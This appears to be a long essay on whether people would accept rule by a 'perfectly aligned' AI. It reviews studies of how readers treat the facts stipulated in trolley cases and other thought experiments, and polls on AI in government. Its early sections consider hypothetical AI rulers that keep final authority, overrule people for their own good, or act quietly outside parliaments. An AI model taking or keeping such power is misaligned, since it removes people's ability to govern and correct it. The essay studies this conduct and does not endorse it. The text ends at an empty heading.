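People may also leave a verdict unquestioned because nobody has drawn their attention to it. Bradford Skow gives the example of *My Side of the Mountain*, a 1959 novel in which a fourteen-year-old boy runs away to live alone in the forest. After several months his father finds him, is impressed, and goes home the next day. Skow didn't question this on first reading, and thinks most readers don't, though many would call it bad parenting if asked. Readers might likewise enjoy a novel about a happy country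 run by an AI and never wonder whether the AI should be in charge. That would be weak evidence of what they would say if a pollster asked.

### Would a perfectly aligned AI agree to rule?

The phrase "perfectly aligned" has a more serious problem. If people want to govern themselves, an AI that shared their values would want them to, so it would refuse to govern or would do so only long enough to hand power back. On this view, the thought experiment contradicts itself, because an AI that kept ruling would not be perfectly aligned.

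The argument relies on three claims that can't all be true:

- The AI holds final political authority permanently.
- The AI does whatever people would most want if they were well informed and had thought it over.
- What they would most want is to hold final political authority themselves.

Anyone who believes the last claim can't accept the other two together, however much they trust the engineers. But the last claim is stronger than it may look, because people can value governing themselves and still value something else more, as someone may value living near their family and still move away for a job. An AI that took account of everything people valued might stay in office because it was preventing famines, and they cared more about that than about governing themselves.

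In the earlier example, Ana gave AI rule 90 points and human rule 100, including 40 for human rule itself. If these are her considered values and the AI serves only her, it should resign. If she had added only 20 points for human rule itself, human rule would have totaled 80 and the AI should stay, but then Ana would want it to. So a perfectly aligned AI that serves only one person never rules over her if she would, on reflection, prefer human rule. An AI that serves many people can rule over some who would prefer human rule, because people's values conflict. Ana might be governed by an AI that most of her fellow citizens wanted, and she could consistently object.

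One way to rescue the thought experiment is to say that the AI is aligned only with people's welfare, such as their health, safety and happiness. It then has no reason to resign unless people become less healthy, safe or happy because they have lost power. This makes the story consistent, but the AI is no longer aligned with everything people care about. If Ana objects, she still accepts the stipulation but is pointing out something the AI's aims leave out. The writer also has to define "welfare", since some people think that running one's own affairs is part of a good life. An AI aligned with welfare in that sense might have to resign.

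Another reply appeals to considered values and adds that people, after enough thought, would no longer want to rule themselves. A writer can stipulate this because it is a claim about what people would want. Ana can imagine a population that has lost interest in politics, but she may think it has lost something valuable. If the writer adds that these people are *right* not to mind, she can reject that as another verdict. She may find it especially hard to imagine that she herself would come to agree, since she would have to imagine seeing her present view as mistaken.

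Or the people might give the AI its authority by consent. Appointing it would then be an act of self-government, and the AI could respect their wish to rule themselves by doing the job they chose it for. Humans still rule in such a story as long as they can dismiss the AI. The President Claude story is arguably of this kind, because Claude 10 has to win an election and, if the usual rules apply, voters can replace it four years later. If the people can't dismiss the AI, only the first generation ever consented to it, and everyone born later lives under a ruler that somebody else chose.

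Handing power back may not solve the problem either. Suppose the AI returns every decision to elected parliaments but would overrule them if they made a terrible mistake. It still holds final authority, because it decides which mistakes are terrible. Some philosophers would call this domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, even if it never does. An AI that wanted people to hold final authority would have to give up the ability to take it back, and accept that they might then do something disastrous.

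### Humans who serve ants

All these replies assume that we know what it would mean for an AI to serve us. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer tests that assumption by reversing the roles. The chapter is mostly short fictional memoirs by humans "aligned" with ants, meaning that they do what the ants would want, as understood through the ants' own concepts. Conitzer asks whether this would be desirable and sets aside whether anyone could bring it about.

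In the opening memoir, humans build bridges for their colony and throw spears at anteaters, with little thought for their own safety. Then the ants start dying in large numbers. Ants have no concept of infectious disease and the humans have never studied it, so the humans carry on with their usual tasks while colonies collapse. In a later memoir, the humans understand the disease, which is fungal, but may only take actions that an ant could recognise. They steer infected ants away from the others but can't use an antifungal treatment, because no ant could understand it, and the colonies collapse again.

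These humans serve the ants faithfully, as ants understand service, and let them die of something humans might have cured. An AI that kept strictly to human concepts could fail us in the same way. Giving it more freedom is also dangerous. In another memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, release them beside the colonies, and kill them there. The anteaters eat some of the ants, and nobody could explain to the ants what is happening.

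The memoir closest to the idea of considered values has a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The Council decides that some ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster, though its members disagree about this. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that could understand space travel would be very different creatures. If the Council gave up and simply maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants, which isn't what people usually mean by alignment.

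An AI ruler could face the same choice over self-government. Suppose people insist on ruling themselves because they can't grasp how much better the AI would do it. By their own concepts, the AI should let them. If it overrules them for their own good, it is acting on its own view of what is good for people, even if that view is correct. If a description says only that the AI is "perfectly aligned", readers can't tell which it would do. A reader who objects to being overruled may therefore be picturing a different AI from a reader who sees no problem.

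One of the memoirs describes a kind of compromise. The humans hold the Ant Hill sacred and never alter it, but they fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect it. The ants don't know what a planet is. A similar AI might leave every parliament and election alone and work outside them to deal with asteroids and new diseases. People would believe they were in charge, but whether they held final authority would depend on what happened if they ever tried to stop that work.

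"The right aims" could also mean whatever is morally right, whether or not it is good for humans. Conitzer wonders what we would say if the right thing were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. A reader who accepts "the right aims" in this sense has accepted an AI that might replace humanity in this way.

Conitzer acknowledges that the comparison with ants has limits. Ants could never follow an explanation of the fungus, but people might follow an AI's reasons if it were only somewhat more intelligent than they are. Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have such an AI in mind. As the gap in understanding widens, people can infer less about how they would live from the stipulation that an AI is perfectly aligned.

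### A description that people can accept

A usable description would leave out the word "aligned". In one such description, an AI makes every final political decision, nobody can remove it, and it never makes a mistake of fact or calculation. Its aims are listed and will not change. Compared with people under the best human government, its citizens live longer, suffer less crime and poverty, are just as free in their private lives and are more satisfied. The interviewer would then ask whether this world is better or worse than one that humans govern.

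People can accept every sentence of this description whether or not they value self-government. They may still disagree about the answer, which is what the interviewer wants to find out. But anyone who values self-government above everything the AI could offer can't accept that a permanent ruler is "aligned with everything people value", and nobody should count that as a failure to imagine such a ruler.

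One drawback of the factual version is that the writer has to choose which results to list, and a respondent who cares about a missing one will fill it in from their own expectations. Ana might assume that children under the AI stop learning to argue about politics, or that nobody writes satire any more. The writer can add a sentence about each, but can't end the list with "and everything else that matters is at least as good". Ana thinks self-government is one of the things that matter to people, so that ending would imply that they haven't lost it.

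## Do people accept stipulated outcomes in other moral thought experiments?

People may not accept the facts in a description of an AI ruler, even if the description contains only facts that anyone could accept. Psychologists have tested whether people accept the stated facts in other thought experiments, none of them about government. They had people judge a story, then asked them what they thought would really happen in it. Many gave answers that didn't match the story.

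### Trolley cases

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five railway workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the man. Since both acts kill one person and save five, researchers have usually looked for a moral difference between them, such as that pushing the man uses his body as a tool. But people might also disapprove of pushing him because they doubt that one man could stop a trolley.

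*Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) uses the term "unconscious realism" for the tendency to replace a story's unrealistic assumptions with more realistic ones without noticing. The researchers recruited people in public places in New York City and Boston to read one of four versions of the footbridge case. The instructions said that the story might be unrealistic and asked readers to suspend disbelief. Only 31 of 664 people reported that they couldn't or wouldn't, and they were left out of the analysis. The rest judged how acceptable the killing was, then estimated how likely the plan was, in reality, to turn out as described, worse or better. People who thought a worse outcome was more likely tended to find the killing less acceptable.

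The effect was small. Going by the published statistics, it explains about 1 per cent of the variation in ratings left over after the other factors, and about 5 per cent in a second experiment with different cases. But it appeared among people who had reported no trouble suspending disbelief, so asking people whether they accept a story doesn't identify everyone who is judging a different version of it.

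Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, asked for the probability of each outcome separately. In their second study, 401 people read one of two stories. In one, a truck driver can swerve into a bystander or hit a car and send the five people inside it over a cliff. In the other, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the reader pushes a man off a cliff. Both stories said that if the reader killed the one person, the five "will not die". Shou and Song estimated, using a statistical model, that readers on average gave the five about a 74 per cent chance of surviving in the car story and an understandably lower chance, about 40 per cent, in the hostage story, where survival depends on the gangster sparing them.

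Readers also found the stated deaths more believable than the stated survivals (77 versus 54 per cent on average). If people generally discount good news more than bad, they will have trouble believing a story about an AI ruler, because nearly everything in it about the AI is good news.

*Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, a later paper by Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), covers more cases. In its first study, 84 people judged 18 dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Nine were "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge case, and nine were "impersonal" ones like the switch case. People gave the five a 100 per cent chance of surviving in only about 14 per cent of their answers. People were more likely to choose to kill if they gave higher estimates that the five would survive as a result, or that the five would die otherwise. When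 the first estimate was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary), the odds of choosing to kill were about twice as high. For the second estimate, they were about two and a half times as high.

In *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018) also found this pattern across seven studies with 968 participants. Even when a story said explicitly what an act would lead to, people substituted their own estimates of how likely that outcome was, and these estimates influenced their moral judgements. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that some features that seem to matter morally, such as whether the agent intends the harm, may affect judgements partly by changing how likely the outcome seems.

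People's answers do depend on the outcomes a story stipulates, though. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Harry can stop a terrorist attack from killing some people, but only by carrying out a plan that kills others. When the plan killed 99 people to save 100, most participants were confident that he shouldn't carry it out. When it killed one to save two, they were about evenly split, and when it killed one to save 100, most were confident that he should. Participants in another experiment responded to stated probabilities, treating a small chance of killing many people much like a large chance of killing few. A plausible reading is that people combine the stated figures with their own expectations.

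### Do people invent doubts to defend a choice?

The estimates might result from the choice rather than cause it. Someone who can't stand the thought of pushing a man off a bridge may say afterwards that it wouldn't have worked, because that sounds better than having no reason. Greene and colleagues raised this worry about their own results.

Shou and Song tested this by dividing participants into three groups. One chose between killing and not killing and then gave estimates, and another gave the estimates first. The third had an extra option in which nobody died: the driver could steer the other way and keep braking, or the reader could stall the gangster until the police arrived. About nine in ten people in this group took it. They had not chosen between killing one person and letting five die, so they had no such choice to defend. Yet their estimates for killing and not killing closely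 matched those of the other groups.

Shou and colleagues repeated the test with four of their dilemmas. They also tried a third option that nobody would want, such as spreading toxic fumes through an entire hospital, in case adding any option affected people's estimates. The estimates again did not differ reliably. But this version is weaker, because the same people estimated the same outcomes three times and could have repeated their earlier answers from memory.

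These results make it unlikely that people invent doubts to defend a choice they have just made, but the results don't show that doubts cause choices. Horror at the thought of pushing James off a cliff could make the act seem both wrong and unlikely to work, even to someone who ends up stalling the gangster. To find out whether doubts affect people's judgements, an experimenter has to change the doubts and see whether the judgements change too.

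Shou and colleagues tried this in a second study by changing a few words. They gave 272 people eight dilemmas. About half the people read that the characters "will" die or survive, and the others read that there was a "100% chance" of it. In all seven dilemmas for which the paper prints figures, more people chose killing when they read "100%". The increase ranged from 4 to 14 percentage points. Support for diverting the trolley rose from 78 to 82 per cent, and support for pushing the man rose from 36 to 43 per cent. (The paper puts the overall effect at 4.3 times the odds, which is hard to square with the separate dilemmas, where the odds rose by 1.3 to 2.3 times.)

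Presumably some readers had taken "will" to mean "probably will". Shou and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that percentages encourage people to calculate. They also did not ask the people who read "100%" what chance they actually had in mind, so those people may still have had some doubt.

### How much of the moral difference remains?

If people treated the footbridge and switch cases differently only because they doubted the stipulated outcomes, people with the same doubts should treat the two cases alike. Several of these studies tested this by statistically adjusting for people's estimates.

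Greene and colleagues compared pushing the man off the bridge with a pole to dropping him through a trapdoor by flipping a switch next to him. After adjustment, people still rated the trapdoor as more acceptable by 0.40 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

In Shou and Song's second study, 73 per cent of people given only two options chose to kill in the car story, compared with 41 per cent in the hostage story. Before adjustment, the odds of choosing to kill were almost four times as high in the car story. After adjustment, they were less than twice as high, and that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.099). But in their smaller first study, with 112 people, the difference was still clear after adjustment.

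The 18 dilemmas are better evidence because they don't depend on one pair of stories. People chose killing in 56 per cent of their answers to impersonal dilemmas and 34 per cent for personal ones. In Shou and colleagues' model, a person with the same four estimates in both kinds of dilemma would still have about 3.5 times the odds of choosing to kill in the impersonal one. The gap between support for diverting the trolley and support for pushing the man was 43 percentage points with "will" and 39 with "100%", so the change of wording had little effect on the difference either.

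The average estimates for the footbridge case help to explain why so much of the difference remains. If the man was pushed, people gave him an 86.4 per cent chance of dying and gave the five a 68.5 per cent chance of surviving. If nobody pushed him, they gave the five a 74.5 per cent chance of dying and gave him an 86.8 per cent chance of surviving. Assuming that the five live or die together, the expected numbers of deaths are:

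- with pushing, 0.864 + (5 × 0.315), or about 2.4
- without pushing, 0.132 + (5 × 0.745), or about 3.9

Someone with average doubts who cared only about the number of deaths would push the man, but only 24 per cent of participants thought that pushing was morally better. Shou and Song also compared each person's estimates with their choice, and found that almost everyone who refused to kill had given estimates that implied killing had the better expected outcome. These people doubted what the story told them, but their doubts were too small to explain their refusal. Like Ana, who preferred human rule while fully accepting that the AI was good, they seem to care about something besides results.

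### The story that was meant to be harmless

Jonathan Haidt's story about Mark and Julie, a brother and sister who have sex once, is closer to the AI ruler's story than trolley cases are. Readers have to accept that an act does no harm, whereas in trolley cases they have to accept that a plan will work. When Haidt and colleagues interviewed people about the story in 2000, 20 per cent at first said that the siblings' behaviour was OK. After an interviewer rebutted the others' reasons, the figure rose only to 32 per cent. Haidt called it moral dumbfounding when people keep a moral judgement they can't give reasons for.

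Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that these people did have a reason, because they never believed the act was harmless. In the first of three studies, 24 students read the story and rated how believable they found four claims, from 0 to 100.

| Claim | Average believability |
|---|---|
| The siblings will keep it secret | 83 |
| They will never do it again | 37 |
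| It will not damage their relationship | 24.75 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 |

Every student rated at least one of the claims at 40 or below. The last two averages don't quite show that people rejected what they were told, though. In the story, the secret makes the siblings feel closer, but there is nothing about how they feel ten years later. Students who expected trouble may have been filling in that gap.

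In the second study, Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students, and 21 disapproved of what the siblings did. These students could choose from a printed list of mostly harm-based reasons and add their own. The interviewer then reminded 19 of them of the contraception, the secrecy and the lack of regrets, and told them it was a given that no harm "has occurred or will occur". None of the 19 changed their minds, but 17 dropped at least one reason. The disapproving students chose fewer of the listed reasons, with the average falling from 2 to 0.3, and 15 of them endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong.

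They looked dumbfounded, but they still did not believe that the act was harmless. When the interviewer asked directly, all 21 said they could not believe that it would have no bad consequences, and 19 said they could not believe that the siblings' relationship would be unharmed. The interviewer pointed out the mismatch to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons about harm. Most explained that they had felt pressure to withdraw them, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

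What people say can therefore differ from what they believe, and firmly repeating a stipulation can widen the difference. Suppose Ben cares only about results but doubts that the AI is perfectly aligned, and an interviewer keeps reminding him that it is. He may well stop mentioning the risk and say "I just don't want a machine in charge." Ana might say the same thing, and the interviewer would wrongly conclude that both value human rule for its own sake.

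Disbelief did not always lead to disapproval, though. Five of the seven students who thought the siblings' behaviour was OK couldn't believe that it would have no bad consequences. Only one of the seven disbelieved the claim about the relationship, so that claim distinguished them much better from the students who disapproved. A survey about AI rule would therefore need to ask about several parts of the description separately, because some doubts may affect the answer and others may not.

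In the third study, Royzman and colleagues asked 53 other students for their moral judgement, then waited four weeks before asking what they believed. This made students less likely to shape their beliefs to fit a judgement they had just given. Even so, those who couldn't believe the relationship would be unharmed were much more likely to have disapproved (a correlation of 0.60). When the researchers controlled for this belief, disgust no longer predicted disapproval.

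Royzman and colleagues then looked for people who had no reason to disapprove. Only 14 of the 53 believed both that the act did no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Ten of these 14 had said that the siblings' behaviour was OK. After interviewing the other four, Royzman and colleagues counted just one of the 53 as dumbfounded, a student who admitted that his views were inconsistent but kept them.

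### Two other readings of the same judgements

People could accept that nobody came to harm and still condemn the siblings for taking a risk, as they condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, tested this explanation with a version in which Julie and Mark are first cousins. Among 238 people, those who thought harm could easily have followed tended to judge the act more wrong (a correlation of 0.64). The correlation was 0.42 for a story about a woman who cooks and eats human flesh.

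In a further experiment, Stanley and colleagues randomly assigned 636 people to read about either three ways the act could have caused harm but didn't, or three neutral ways events could have gone differently. Thinking about the possible harms raised ratings of wrongness from 4.57 to 5.04 out of 7 for the cousins and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the cannibal. These effects are small (0.23 and 0.29 of a standard deviation), but because the assignment was random, they show that drawing attention to possible harm affects the moral judgement.

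Someone who reasons this way hasn't rejected the stipulation. Similarly, people might accept that an AI has ruled well for 200 years and still condemn the generation that put it in power for doing so without knowing how it would turn out. They might even think the resulting world is better than a human-governed one.

In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues doubt that Royzman and colleagues found the real basis of people's judgements. Someone who agrees that the siblings might come to harm doesn't necessarily disapprove for that reason. They might have disapproved anyway and welcomed a respectable reason when they saw one on a questionnaire. McHugh and colleagues also point out that Royzman and colleagues' own screening left four people dumbfounded, which is significantly more than none. The number fell to one only after interviewers confronted the four with their inconsistencies,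 which is itself a form of social pressure.

McHugh and colleagues therefore set a stricter test for whether someone had a reason. In their first study, participants had to mention the reason unprompted as well as endorse it later. In the second, they also had to apply the harm principle consistently in other situations, and few people did all three. With these criteria, the researchers again found evidence of dumbfounding.

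The stricter test may instead undercount people who have reasons, since people can express a reason badly or apply it inconsistently. The first Royzman study also provides evidence against the idea that people were inventing reasons. Those 24 students rated believability without being asked for a moral judgement, and they still doubted that the act was harmless. They might have silently condemned the siblings and then looked for reasons, but they had no stated judgement to defend.

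McHugh and colleagues' criticism matters for any check of whether people believed the stipulation, because someone who rejects the AI ruler may say afterwards that it would probably have gone wrong even if that doubt had no influence on their answer. Counting every doubter as someone who misjudged the case would therefore overestimate how often disbelief affected answers, while assuming that people accept the stipulation once they stop mentioning doubts would underestimate it.

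### Perfect prediction

People can also misread a story without doubting anything they notice in it. *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics* (Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols, 2017) mentions an older experiment in which people listened to a story about God answering two prayers. They later recalled that God had finished with one prayer before turning to the other, although the story gave no order. When asked elsewhere in the study, the same people said that God could do two things at once, but they did not use this belief when they imagined the story.

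Rose and colleagues suspected that something similar happens in thought experiments about free will. In *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014) had asked people to imagine neuroscientists who can predict every decision from brain activity with 100 per cent accuracy, before the person is aware of deciding. Most said that choices could still be free in such a world, unless the story suggested that somebody was manipulating the person. Nahmias and colleagues took this as evidence that the ordinary idea of free will is compatible with perfect prediction, but they acknowledged that the inference would be doubtful if people had not taken in that the predictions were perfect.

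Rose and colleagues checked this with the same material. In one version, neuroscientists correctly predict that Jill will vote for a candidate named Green. In the other, they manipulate her brain so that she votes for Black. The story stayed on the screen while people answered. In the prediction version, 94 per cent said Jill chose freely, and in the manipulation version nobody did.

Rose and colleagues then looked at the people who called Jill's predicted choice free. Of these, 69 per cent said that she could have voted for someone else even after the brain activity that predicted her vote, and 84 per cent said that she could have changed her mind on becoming aware of her decision. A third question was similar, and 60 per cent answered all three in the way that Rose and colleagues count as a misreading. They conclude that people had read into the story their own view that a free person can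 always do otherwise.

That conclusion depends on what people meant by "could". A driver who kept to the speed limit could have gone faster, even if everyone who knows her was certain that she wouldn't. In the same sense, Jill could have voted for someone else if she had wanted to, even though the prediction was bound to come true. Some of the 60 per cent may have meant this, in which case they understood the story. It would be clearer to ask people whether the neuroscientists' prediction might have turned out wrong.

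In a second experiment, Rose and colleagues used a statistical analysis to argue that the judgement about free will causes the misreading, rather than the reverse. But they measured both at the same time, so the analysis can't show which causes which. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* explains the original result differently. It reports a new study in which most people again found free will consistent with complete and perfect prediction, and it argues that most people have no detailed theory of what makes the mind work. If so, they have less of a theory to read into the story.

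Rose and colleagues distinguish *importing*, which means adding details that the story leaves open, from *intruding*, which means adding details that contradict it. The distinction also applies to stories about AI rule. If the story doesn't mention explanations, people who imagine that the AI never explains its decisions are importing a detail, and the writer can correct them by adding a sentence. People who imagine that the AI might one day turn on its citizens are contradicting the story, and another sentence may not help, since participants contradicted the story about Jill even though they had it in front of them the whole time.

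### From trolleys to AI rulers

In the trolley studies, most of the moral difference between cases usually remained after researchers adjusted for participants' doubt about the stipulated outcomes. That result is not a good guide to AI rule, because the stakes are structured differently. Suppose someone cares only about the number of deaths, and the five people in a trolley case will certainly die if nobody acts. This person would kill one to save the five as long as the plan had more than a 20 per cent chance of working, so even strong doubt need not change their choice.

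In the earlier invented example of an AI ruler, where misaligned rule would be a catastrophe, someone who cared only about results would switch to human rule once their doubt about the AI's alignment reached about 2.8 per cent. Readers of the footbridge case had, on average, 31.5 per cent doubt that pushing the man would save the five. Even a tenth of that doubt about the AI ruler would change the answer of everyone who cared only about results and shared the values in that example. A level of doubt that leaves most trolley judgements unchanged could therefore fully explain a vote against the AI.

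The siblings' story is a better guide to how much doubt to expect. Students rated the believability of "It will not damage their relationship", a claim about the siblings' lives from then on, at about 25 out of 100 on average. "The AI will never change for the worse" covers a much longer period and a far more powerful agent. But students know far more about families than anyone knows about living under an AI ruler, so people's doubts about an AI ruler might be much weaker or much stronger. Only experiments that describe AI deciders can measure those doubts.

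The believability ratings themselves need care. A person can find a claim incredible and still reason perfectly well from it, as readers do when they judge whether a talking wolf in a fable behaved badly. A low rating shows that someone doubts the claim, but not that the doubt affected their judgement. A survey about AI rule could therefore ask three separate questions:

- Does the story say that the AI might ever go wrong?
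- How likely do you think it is that such an AI would go wrong?
- When you compared the two worlds, did you allow for that chance?

Someone who answers "no", "very likely" and "no" has understood the story, disbelieves it and reports having set the disbelief aside. That report may not be reliable on its own, because Greene and colleagues found that doubts were associated with harsher judgements even among people who had reported no trouble suspending disbelief. Pollsters could check it by varying how bad misaligned rule would be, the same test that distinguished Ana from Ben.

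Pollsters could also borrow Shou and Song's third option. Some respondents would choose only between AI rule and human rule. Others could also choose a world in which humans govern themselves, with AI advice, and get results just as good as the AI ruler's. Most people offered this option would probably take it, so they wouldn't have to defend a choice between the other two. The pollsters would then ask everyone how likely the AI ruler was to go wrong. If the people who rejected the AI when they had only two options thought it much more likely to go wrong than people offered the third option did, some of their doubt might be an excuse for a preference they already had.

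## Do people still prefer human deciders when the AI is described as equally good or better?

Most polls about AI in politics don't describe the AI, so people have to imagine both it and the politicians it would replace, and their answers depend on what they think of each. Some polls and experiments tell people that the AI performs well, and a few vary how well it performs, which shows whether people's reluctance fades as the AI improves.

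### Polls on letting AI make political decisions

In 2019, a quarter of 2,500 European adults surveyed by Spain's IE University said they would prefer AI to politicians for making policy decisions (Bischof, 2019). Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, found much less enthusiasm in November 2024. They asked people how far they would support "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" over the next few years, from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). The average was 1.40 among 990 people in the UK and 2.21 among 2,117 people in Japan. Nearly four in five UK respondents gave the lowest answer. Using AI to help politicians make better decisions was more popular, averaging 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan, but still below the midpoint.

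The question didn't indicate how good the AI's decisions would be, so respondents had to guess. Pickering and colleagues also asked people whether AI scared them, whether they thought it beneficial and whether they knew how it could help them. People with favourable attitudes were only slightly more willing to let AI decide. Going by the published coefficients, an otherwise average Briton who gave the most favourable answers to all three questions would score about 2.1, which is still on the opposing side of the scale. This could reflect a settled preference for human politicians, or it could reflect doubt that AI could run a country, which people can have even if they find AI useful and unthreatening in general.

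American voters under 40 seemed far keener in a poll sponsored by the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a survey of 1,496 of them, in which 41 per cent supported taking power away from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control most public policy, while 49 per cent opposed it.

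In the full question, from Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), people first read that many Americans were unhappy with the effectiveness of officials and politicians. They were then asked about the proposal "if AI continues to improve", without being told how good the AI would become or reading about any of its failings. Heartland's Donald Kendal thought many supporters were asking themselves "how could it get any worse if we were to put AI in charge?" If so, they supported AI rule because they thought poorly of current human government, and may not have believed that the AI was any good.

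The same poll asked about putting an AI in command of the world's biggest armed forces, with the stated aim of cutting deaths in war. Of the poll's three proposals, this was the only one with an explicitly good aim, and it had the least support, at 35 per cent. But armies are more dangerous than legislatures, so support might have been even lower without the stated aim. People could also have accepted that this was the aim while doubting that the AI would stick to it.

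Polls from 2026 mostly measure trust in existing AI. YouGov (2026) found that 23 per cent of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 32 per cent to make unbiased ones. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 people in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision about hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. For each of these decisions, 45 to 54 per cent didn't want AI involved at all.

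*Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) found that people in the UK and Japan were fairly open to AI handling routine administration, but less so when decisions were complex or left room for discretion. People could give these answers either because they expect AI to make more mistakes in such decisions, or because they value human rule for its own sake and see such decisions as closer to ruling.

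### Polls that assume the AI is better

In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll asked 1,397 Americans to suppose there was proof that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. Three per cent would rely solely on the AI, 14 per cent would rely solely on a human, and 81 per cent wanted both. Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at Quinnipiac, said this reflected a lack of trust in AI.

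But people could accept the proof and still want both. Suppose the AI misses 5 tumours in every 100 and the human misses 10. If the human's misses are independent of the AI's, both will miss the same tumour only once in 200. Respondents were told that the AI is more accurate than a human, not that it is more accurate than the two together. The 14 per cent who chose the human alone, despite its lower accuracy, either didn't believe the proof or wanted something other than accuracy.

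In the same poll, 80 per cent said they would be unwilling to have a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor. The much higher rate of rejection could be because nobody told them the AI would be a good supervisor, or because a supervisor has authority over people and a scan reader doesn't.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans to rate ten occupations each, from a total of 940, and varied the quality of the AI. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that respondents accepted automation in about 30 per cent of occupations with today's AI, and in 58 per cent when they imagined a more advanced AI that was cheaper and more efficient than a human. Between 94 and 96 per cent were happy for AI to assist human workers.

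Much of the resistance therefore seems to have been doubt about performance. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), separates such doubts from objections of principle that persist however capable the AI is. According to teaching slides from Victoria University of Wellington, people treated only a narrow set of occupations as off limits on moral grounds. That leaves many of the remaining 42 per cent of occupations unexplained. In some of them, "cheaper and more efficient" may have been the wrong assurance. An efficient judge could decide cases quickly but badly, and a person who rejected such a judge might accept a wise one.

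Committed opponents of AI may be less responsive to assurances. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies in which most participants didn't oppose AI, but most of those who did said their views wouldn't change even if it proved beneficial. The researchers call this indifference to consequences "the hallmark of moral conviction". The studies covered art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions, according to a passage by the researchers in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026).

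The opponents were predicting how they would react to evidence that many of them presumably never expect to see. Someone who is sure that AI does harm may take "even if it proved beneficial" to mean "even if the companies said it was beneficial" and so answer no. To learn what such people think of a beneficial AI, a researcher would have to describe one, ask them to judge it, and then ask whether they believed the description.

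### Doctors, judges and self-driving cars

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine studies of decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People preferred humans to make these decisions, and in two of the studies they did so even when the machine's decision turned out well. But a good outcome is only weak evidence that the machine decides well, because a reader can accept that the patient survived and still think the machine was lucky. Bigman and Gray also tried limiting the machine to advice, making it seem more able to feel, and describing it as more expert. Some of these changes reduced the aversion, but it was hard to eliminate.

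People who are told that an AI performs well on average may also doubt that it will perform well for them. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less willing to use medical care from an AI than from a human, and less sensitive to differences in performance when the provider was an AI. They worried that a machine would overlook what was unusual about them. When the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, the resistance went away. Similarly, a reader who learns that citizens live longer under an AI ruler might doubt that they would live longer themselves.

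Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than the same proceedings before a human. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and gave decisions that people could understand. It also seemed to depend more on whether people thought the ruling was accurate and the judge thorough than on whether they thought the judge could see a litigant's point of view. Much of the apparent preference for human judges may therefore have been doubt about the quality of the AI's work.

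People may also prefer human deciders because humans can use discretion. *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms* (Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2022) found, in experiments with real money at stake, that participants preferred a human who could use discretion to an algorithm that rigidly applied a fairness principle. A second experiment traced this preference to the human's freedom to depart from the principle, not to a preference for humans as such. A well-aligned AI ruler could presumably make exceptions too, but readers who are used to computers that can't may imagine one that never does.

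A disagreement that seems to be about values can come from different expectations. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) told 400 people about the benefits and dangers of AI, including that it might develop its own goals and hurt humans. More socially conservative people were less comfortable with driverless cars. After Castelo and Ward accounted for how risky each person thought the cars were, this association went from −0.20 to 0.03, where 0 means no association. For comfort with AI in general, the association shrank only from −0.14 to −0.09, so perceived risk explained the association much better for driverless cars than for AI in general.

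Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, randomly assigned 5,904 Americans to read about either a human or a machine doing the same thing. Participants judged machines mainly by the harm they caused, but judged humans by both harm and intention. If that holds for rulers, telling readers that an AI means well may reassure them less than telling them that a king does. Participants tended to judge machines more harshly when someone was physically hurt, and humans more harshly when the action was unfair.

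### Experiments on AI in public decisions

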